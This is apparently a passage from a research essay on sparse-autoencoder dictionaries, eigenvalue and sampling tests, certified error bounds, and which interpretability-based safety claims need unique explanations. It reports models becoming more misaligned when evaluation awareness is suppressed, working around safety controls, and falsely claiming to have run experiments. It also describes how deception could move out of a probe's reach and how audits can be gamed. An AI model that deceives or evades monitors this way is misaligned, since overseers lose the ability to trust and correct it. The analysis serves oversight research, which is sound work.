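The smallest eigenvalue is easy to compute directly. For 80 atoms, building G and finding its eigenvalues takes around ten million operations, so a million sets would take about 10¹³, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. The average takes even less computation and is easy to use as a training penalty, but these advantages matter much less when checking a finished dictionary.

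If the smallest eigenvalue is 0.4, every vector on those 80 atoms keeps at least 40% of its squared length. If it is zero, the corresponding eigenvector is a witness that anyone can verify. If it is small but positive, the eigenvector is a near-witness. The smallest eigenvalue for 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions is typically about 0.46.

A large eigenvalue is still a guarantee for an SAE that only allows positive coefficients. A small one is only a reason to look further, because the eigenvector may have the wrong signs to produce two valid codes.

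A well-funded laboratory could even check the union of supports for every pair of inputs in a dataset. The 512 million tokens in the Pythia experiments form about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ pairs, which would take the largest supercomputers roughly two weeks to check. If every union passed, no two codes on supports from that dataset could produce the same activation. With noise, though, another code might use a support that the encoder never chose, which this check wouldn't cover.

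### What a clean sample establishes

Most laboratories would test a sample instead. Suppose we draw n independent pairs of inputs, compute the smallest eigenvalue for each pair's union, and find none below a threshold fixed in advance. If the true rate of violations were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so we can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about 3/n.

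Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no events doesn't show that a treatment never causes them, and recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were. For a dictionary, the smallest eigenvalue tests each union thoroughly, while the average could miss a violation that is in the sample.

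A million clean pairs bound the rate at about three in a million. The pairs have to be independent, so they should come from two million separate inputs. Preferably, these inputs come from different documents, because neighbouring tokens tend to activate similar atoms. Reusing each input in many pairs covers more unions but doesn't improve the bound the way new independent pairs would.

The span test needs only one input at a time, so testing a million inputs without finding a violation gives the same bound per input. Under that bound, a model that processes a billion tokens a day could still encounter up to 3,000 violations daily. The approximate RIP allows none, and no finite sample can establish that the rate is exactly zero.

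Tests on observed activations are particularly weak for rare atoms. If two atoms are each active on one token in a million, and never together, a random pair of tokens contains both with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹². A sample of a million pairs would almost certainly miss them. A laptop can easily fix this for two atoms by comparing every pair in the dictionary, which takes seconds. A dependence among ten rare atoms is much harder to find, whether by sampling activations or by comparing atoms directly.

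The bound also holds only for the distribution the sample came from. It does not cover a new language, a fine-tuned model or inputs chosen to cause a failure.

### Testing whether a sparse code exists

Property testing is a branch of computer science that studies how to check whether an object has a property using very few measurements. A tester must accept objects that have the property and reject those that are far from having it, but it may accept or reject objects in between.

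*Testing Sparsity over Known and Unknown Bases* (Barman, Bhattacharyya and Ghoshal, 2016) gives tests for whether an observed activation has a sparse code. When the dictionary is known, the test uses random projections of the activation. It accepts if the activation has an exact k-sparse code, and usually rejects if no code with up to about k/ε² atoms comes within ε of the activation. The test runs in polynomial time for any dictionary, although finding the best k-sparse code is NP-hard in general.

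The gap between k and k/ε² is large at the size of an SAE. If we ignore an unspecified constant, k = 40 and ε = 0.4 give 250 atoms. For ε below about 0.23, the number exceeds 768, and that many atoms can normally reproduce any activation exactly, so the test would reject nothing.

Their second test checks whether *some* dictionary with the RIP gives every activation in a collection an approximately sparse code. The theorem requires ε to be below 0.01 but above the eighth root of k/N, which is 0.56 in the running example. Both conditions can hold only if the dictionary has more than 10¹⁶ atoms for every active one.

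Neither test establishes uniqueness, either. An activation that passes the first may have many sparse codes, and a dataset that passes the second may fit many dictionaries. Defining a tester for exact code uniqueness in the same way would not help. A tiny random perturbation gives any dictionary a spark of 769, so every dictionary is close to one with unique codes, and a tester that accepts every dictionary would satisfy the definition.

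## Which safety claims need a unique dictionary, and what guarantee do they need?

A laboratory can use a 4,096-atom dictionary to support many claims about a model even if it can't prove that the dictionary is unique. How much the missing proof matters depends on the claim. Most claims that safety researchers base on features fall into four groups.

| Claim | Does it need a unique dictionary? | What guarantee is enough? |
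|---|---|---|
| Changing this feature changes this behaviour | No | A controlled experiment on a sample of inputs |
| This feature is active whenever the model does X | No | Measured error rates, or a bound over a stated set of inputs |
| The model has no feature for X | Every equally good dictionary must also lack X | A worst-case proof for the literal claim; a tested search for "we would probably have found it" |
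| Features match across runs or models | Only for the claim that no other dictionary would fit | Approximate matching on a sample of runs |

### Changing a feature changes a behaviour

Researchers test this kind of claim by steering. They add a multiple of a direction to a model's activations, or subtract it, and record what the model then does. The outcome depends on the model, the direction and the amount, but not on the other atoms in the dictionary, so finding a rival dictionary would not invalidate the result.

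The direction doesn't have to come from a dictionary. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes tests that suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes similar ones. Researchers took the difference between activations on contrasting prompts, such as one about a simulated test and another about an ordinary conversation, and subtracted a little of it at every layer. They tried three directions on 200 scenarios. One clearly reduced how often Claude Mythos 5 mentioned being tested and increased its misaligned behaviour. The other two had smaller and less consistent effects.

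They also tried five control directions with no relevant meaning, such as the difference between a sentence about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. These had comparable or smaller effects on misaligned behaviour. The comparable effects make it harder to attribute the increase to the model's representation of being tested. More scenarios and controls could resolve this, but a uniqueness proof could not.

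Uniqueness matters a little when the experiment *removes* a feature, because the amount to remove depends on the code. In the red-square example, removing "red" from 2e₁ + e₂ leaves e₂ if the encoder gives the code with two units of "red". If it gives the code that also uses "red square", removing "red" leaves e₁ + e₂, which is still partly red. Either experiment is valid if the researchers say which encoder they used. They need unique codes only to claim that they removed the true amount of "red".

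### A feature is active whenever the model does X

Two dictionaries could contain different atoms that both detect deception well, and a monitoring team could use either. The team needs to know how often its detector misses deception and how often it raises a false alarm. If the detector misses none of 1,000 independent examples of deception, its miss rate is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, by the sampling rule from the previous section.

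Anthropic monitored internal activations on a large scale while training Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, an automated pipeline monitored samples of training transcripts using SAE features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and evaluation awareness.

Getting examples with reliable labels is the hard part. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three measures of evaluation awareness. The first used probes, which measure how far an activation points in a chosen direction. The second used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that turns an activation into a short written description. For the third, Anthropic asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test.

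All three measures tended to be higher for more suspicious scenarios but correlated only weakly with one another. Test scenarios built from real coding sessions had about the same probe scores as ordinary use, but much higher NLA scores. Anthropic can't tell whether the measures capture different kinds of awareness or are just noisy. Without a trusted label for each transcript, nobody can calculate a miss rate for any of them. Unique codes wouldn't solve this, because they don't establish what an atom means.

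False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A detector that caught every such case but also flagged 1% of harmless completions would produce at least 100 false alarms for each real case. That might be acceptable if people or other models review the flagged cases, but not if the detector shuts the model down automatically.

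If "whenever" means every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried, testing a sample cannot establish the claim. That requires a mathematical bound over the whole set, which is sometimes possible to compute.

### The model has no feature for X

Here a rival dictionary can overturn the claim. In the coloured-shapes example, the dictionary of nine combined atoms has atoms for "blue square" and the other blue shapes, but none for "blue" itself. An auditor who searched it for "blue" would find nothing, even though the dictionary of six atoms has that atom and explains the same data perfectly.

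The claim does not require full uniqueness, since equally good dictionaries may differ in other ways as long as they all lack X. But the usual kind of uniqueness is not enough either, because a proof that holds N and k fixed would not exclude the six-atom dictionary. The feature might also lie in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

Something like this happened with Claude Mythos 5. Using an NLA, Anthropic found that in some coding tasks the model's activations often reflected the presence of a grader, even when its text didn't mention one. Probes supported this finding. Steering against these representations changed how the model presented its work and lowered its training reward, so the representations had some causal role. This work used a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released. But the researchers could not measure the same grader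 awareness with SAEs. They suggest that either the SAEs lacked the relevant features or the procedure for interpreting features was inadequate. A team with only the SAEs might have reported that the model had no such representation.

The gap may be very large for rare concepts. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the known features would be about 3% of the total.

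Auditors can make the weaker claim that their search would probably have found X if it were there. They can test this by planting X in a model themselves. Amodei describes an experiment in which one team gave a model an alignment flaw and several other teams tried to identify it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Repeating this with many different flaws would give an estimate of how often the method works, at least for flaws similar to the planted ones.

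### Features match across runs or models

We can directly measure how many atoms two dictionaries for the same layer share, so a claim about that overlap doesn't need a uniqueness theorem. A claim about future training runs can rest on a sample of runs, as in the retraining studies. Uniqueness is needed only for the stronger claim that the runs agree because no other dictionary would fit.

Cosine similarity between atoms from two different models is usually meaningless because the models' activation spaces have different coordinates. Researchers can instead run both models on the same inputs and compare when the features are active.

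System cards sometimes depend on this kind of match without needing a dictionary. The NLA analysis of Claude Mythos 5.1 used only activations from an early snapshot of the model, so Anthropic has to assume that the released model's representations are similar enough for the findings to apply to it. An approximate match on a sample of inputs would support that assumption reasonably well, and researchers could measure the match by repeating part of the analysis on the released model.

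### Bounding an error that is too hard to compute

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove worst-case bounds on how badly SAEs and transcoders can fail over a whole set of activations, including ones nobody has observed. Transcoders are similar to SAEs, but they imitate one of a model's processing steps instead of rebuilding an activation.

An SAE is *δ-equivalent* to the model on a set of activations if, for every activation in the set, no coordinate of the reconstruction is off by more than δ. For a transcoder, the condition compares its output with that of the step it imitates. (This δ is an error per coordinate and is unrelated to the δ in the RIP.) The smallest such δ, written δ*, is usually too hard to compute, and checking properties of this kind is NP-hard for neural networks in general. Ladner and Althoff therefore bound δ* from above and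 below.

The lower bound comes from a search. If the search finds an activation in the set with an error of 3 in some coordinate, δ* is at least 3.

The upper bound comes from a *sound but incomplete* verifier. Every bound it certifies is true, but it may fail to certify other true bounds.

The verifier starts with a box in which each coordinate of the activation can move by up to ε in either direction. It first calculates the range of every encoder unit over this box. For a unit with weights 0.6 and −0.8 and ε = 0.1, the result can move by at most 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14. If it is 0.5 at the centre of the box, it stays between 0.36 and 0.64. In an SAE that sets only negative results to zero, this feature is therefore active for every activation in the box, including those nobody has tested.

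Next, for each unit that is positive in one part of the box and negative in another, the verifier replaces the function that sets negative values to zero with a straight line plus a margin large enough to contain the function. It can then multiply by the decoder, subtract the activation and compute an upper bound on the error. Because of the margins, this bound can overestimate the largest error but never underestimate it.

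For an SAE of this type, the computation grows as M²N, which is about 2.4 billion for M = 768 dimensions and N = 4,096 atoms. In the experiments, a laptop typically needed about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer. This is feasible because the verifier checks one encoder on one box and accepts a loose answer, instead of examining every set of 80 atoms.

TopK autoencoders are harder to verify because each feature's output also depends on the other features' activations. The verifier sorts features into those that are always among the k largest, those that never are, and those it can't classify, then assumes the worst combination of the unclassified ones. On the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, with a dictionary of 131,072 features, the median lower and upper bounds on δ* were 0.055 and 0.225 for the smallest sets of activations. For the largest sets, nearly every feature was unclassified, and the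 bounds were 0.187 and 1.935, about a factor of ten apart.

In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers. The rising lower bound shows that the SAEs become less accurate there, so the trend isn't only due to the verifier overestimating their error.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained an SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty on the size of the error set that the verifier computes. The certified bound fell by about 90%. The SAE also became sparser, averaging 13.9 active features instead of 74.4, though its ordinary reconstruction got slightly worse.

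The bound was still large after the 90% reduction. With the default settings, the median certified error after retraining was about 50 per coordinate, while the boxes typically allowed each coordinate to move by only about 0.7. For a quarter of the sentences, the certified error was above 870. The benefit of retraining also depended on box size. With ε = 0.01 for every sentence, retraining raised the median bound from 11 to 30.

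The results for individual features are weaker still. A feature among the 20 most active is certain to stay there throughout the box if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value. With this test, the verifier could prove this for only two or three of the top 20 features. The others may or may not drop out.

One reason is that a box in 768 dimensions has extreme corners. If a unit's weights are equal in size and their vector has length 1, the worst point in the box changes its value by about 28ε, while a random point typically changes it by about 0.6ε. Many of these corners may not correspond to any real input. The instability also comes partly from GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of even the mildest changes to the input. A faithful description of an unstable model should change when the model's behavior does. Stability is also easy to achieve without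 being useful, since an SAE whose active features never changed would be perfectly stable.

These guarantees apply to one layer at a time. The researchers built each layer's box from activations recorded at that layer, so the proof doesn't cover an altered input whose activation falls outside the box. To combine the guarantees across layers, they would have to prove that every activation in one layer's box produces an activation inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes were about five times too small for that.

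The bounds also don't establish uniqueness. The rival encoders Nelson and colleagues construct for a fixed dictionary produce identical reconstructions, so any δ certified for one holds for the others, even though they use different atoms. A small δ doesn't prove completeness either, because, as Ladner and Althoff note, a faithful network with too few features may never represent an unsafe feature.

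### When the worst case matters

A detector that fails on three inputs in a million may be excellent if ordinary users choose the inputs. But someone who benefits from a failure can keep searching for an input that causes one and use it repeatedly. The average failure rate then no longer predicts how often the detector will fail, so the guarantee has to cover every input that person could choose.

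Amodei's essay includes both a statistical goal and a worst-case goal. The first is a "brain scan" that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. Amodei also hopes that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's restrictions. That would need a worst-case guarantee, because the people looking for jailbreaks choose the inputs.

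The dictionary may also come from someone with an interest in the result. A company could train 20 dictionaries and submit the one that makes its model look best. If each had a 5% chance of passing an audit by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. The company could also plant a near-witness in the dictionary it submits.

This doesn't always force the auditor to use worst-case methods. If the company has to commit to a dictionary before the auditor draws a fresh sample of inputs, the sampling bound holds however the company chose the dictionary. The auditor could also train another dictionary independently. A worst-case proof is necessary when the claim covers inputs that an interested party may choose later, or when the auditor must rely on a mathematical property, such as unique codes, that a sample can't establish. In those cases the auditor can require a certificate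 and reject any dictionary without one, though this will exclude some good dictionaries.

Selection can have the same effect even if nobody intends it. If developers trained a model to lower its score on a deception probe, they might remove the deception or move it to where the probe can't detect it. The probe's earlier error rate would then be unreliable. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that its probes had revealed, but never used the probe scores directly as a training signal.

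### Do audits need a single explanation?

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) starts its case for stable explanations from the purpose of an audit, which is that two auditors should reach the same conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their systems' general logic, and Mahale asks whether interpretability could supply that documentation.

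The study concerns circuits, which are subsets of a network's internal connections that supposedly produce a behaviour. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to disable a connection and how to score the result, using only options from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour was located and how many of the model's components it involved.

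Two combinations of settings produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to a widely distributed circuit in the early layers, and the second most common to a sparse circuit in the late layers. The scoring method was the most influential choice, but the statements still differed in 59.4% of pairs after it was standardised. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27.1% of pairs differed.

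Mahale proposes that evidence is fit to file only if the most common statement accounts for a large enough share of the results, such as 80%, 90% or 95%. The observed share was 41.1%. The 80% standard is fairly lenient, because two auditors who chose settings independently would still disagree about a third of the time.

This is strong evidence against presenting one circuit as *the* explanation, but it covers only one small model and one task. About half of the surviving results also used the same scoring method, although the study was designed to use four methods equally. The circuits were more stable than random circuits of the same size, so they weren't arbitrary.

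In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) propose that researchers routinely repeat circuit discovery on resampled data and publish the results to show how uncertain their circuits are. Researchers usually find a circuit by scoring each component's importance, measured by how much the model's output changes when they replace that component's activity with its activity on a different input. The score is exact for a given pair of inputs but varies widely between pairs. Méloux and colleagues repeated circuit discovery on 100 resampled versions of a dataset, also varied the methods, and found that the circuits were unstable in almost every respect.

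Resampling shows how much a result depends on the data, but not how much it depends on the analyst's other choices. In Mahale's study, fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, lowered the disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An analyst who resampled the prompts but kept every other setting fixed could therefore have reported a stable statement that another competent analyst would contradict.

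Others accept decompositions that are useful but not unique. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks, from "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to understand the mechanism completely. On the pragmatic view, a tool is worth using if it finds problems that people can confirm in some other way.

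In a coding conversation examined in the audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, the model wrote that one of its two strategies for a game had won decisively "in my runs". The NLA descriptions indicated that it had never run the experiment. Anthropic could confirm this without trusting the descriptions, let alone proving them unique, because the model had no tool for running code in that conversation. Claude grouped the audit's findings into patterns of behaviour, which people then reviewed.

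The pragmatic view is convincing when interpretability *finds* a problem, since the finding can be checked independently. It is weaker when a laboratory uses interpretability to assure others that there is no problem, because there may be no other evidence to check. Barez and colleagues themselves warn that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly if they rest on incomplete understanding. The case for requiring stable explanations is strongest for these assurances and for legal documents that describe one mechanism as the reason for a decision.

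An explanation can be certifiable without being unique. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses neural network verifiers to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full model's over a continuous region of inputs, though its experiments cover only vision models. It also gives a toy network with six components and two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose output always equals x₂. One component computes x₂ directly. Two others compute x₁ and "x₁ differs from x₂", which together also determine x₂. Both circuits reproduce the network's output exactly, and neither contains a smaller circuit that does.

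Two auditors who searched this network separately might file different explanations. But if the company filed one circuit with a proof, both could check the proof and agree that the circuit was valid. That would meet part of Mahale's demand without requiring a unique explanation. The company could still choose whichever valid circuit looked most favourable. For instance, if it filed the single component, it could truthfully say that this circuit ignores x₁, but not that every valid explanation of the network does.
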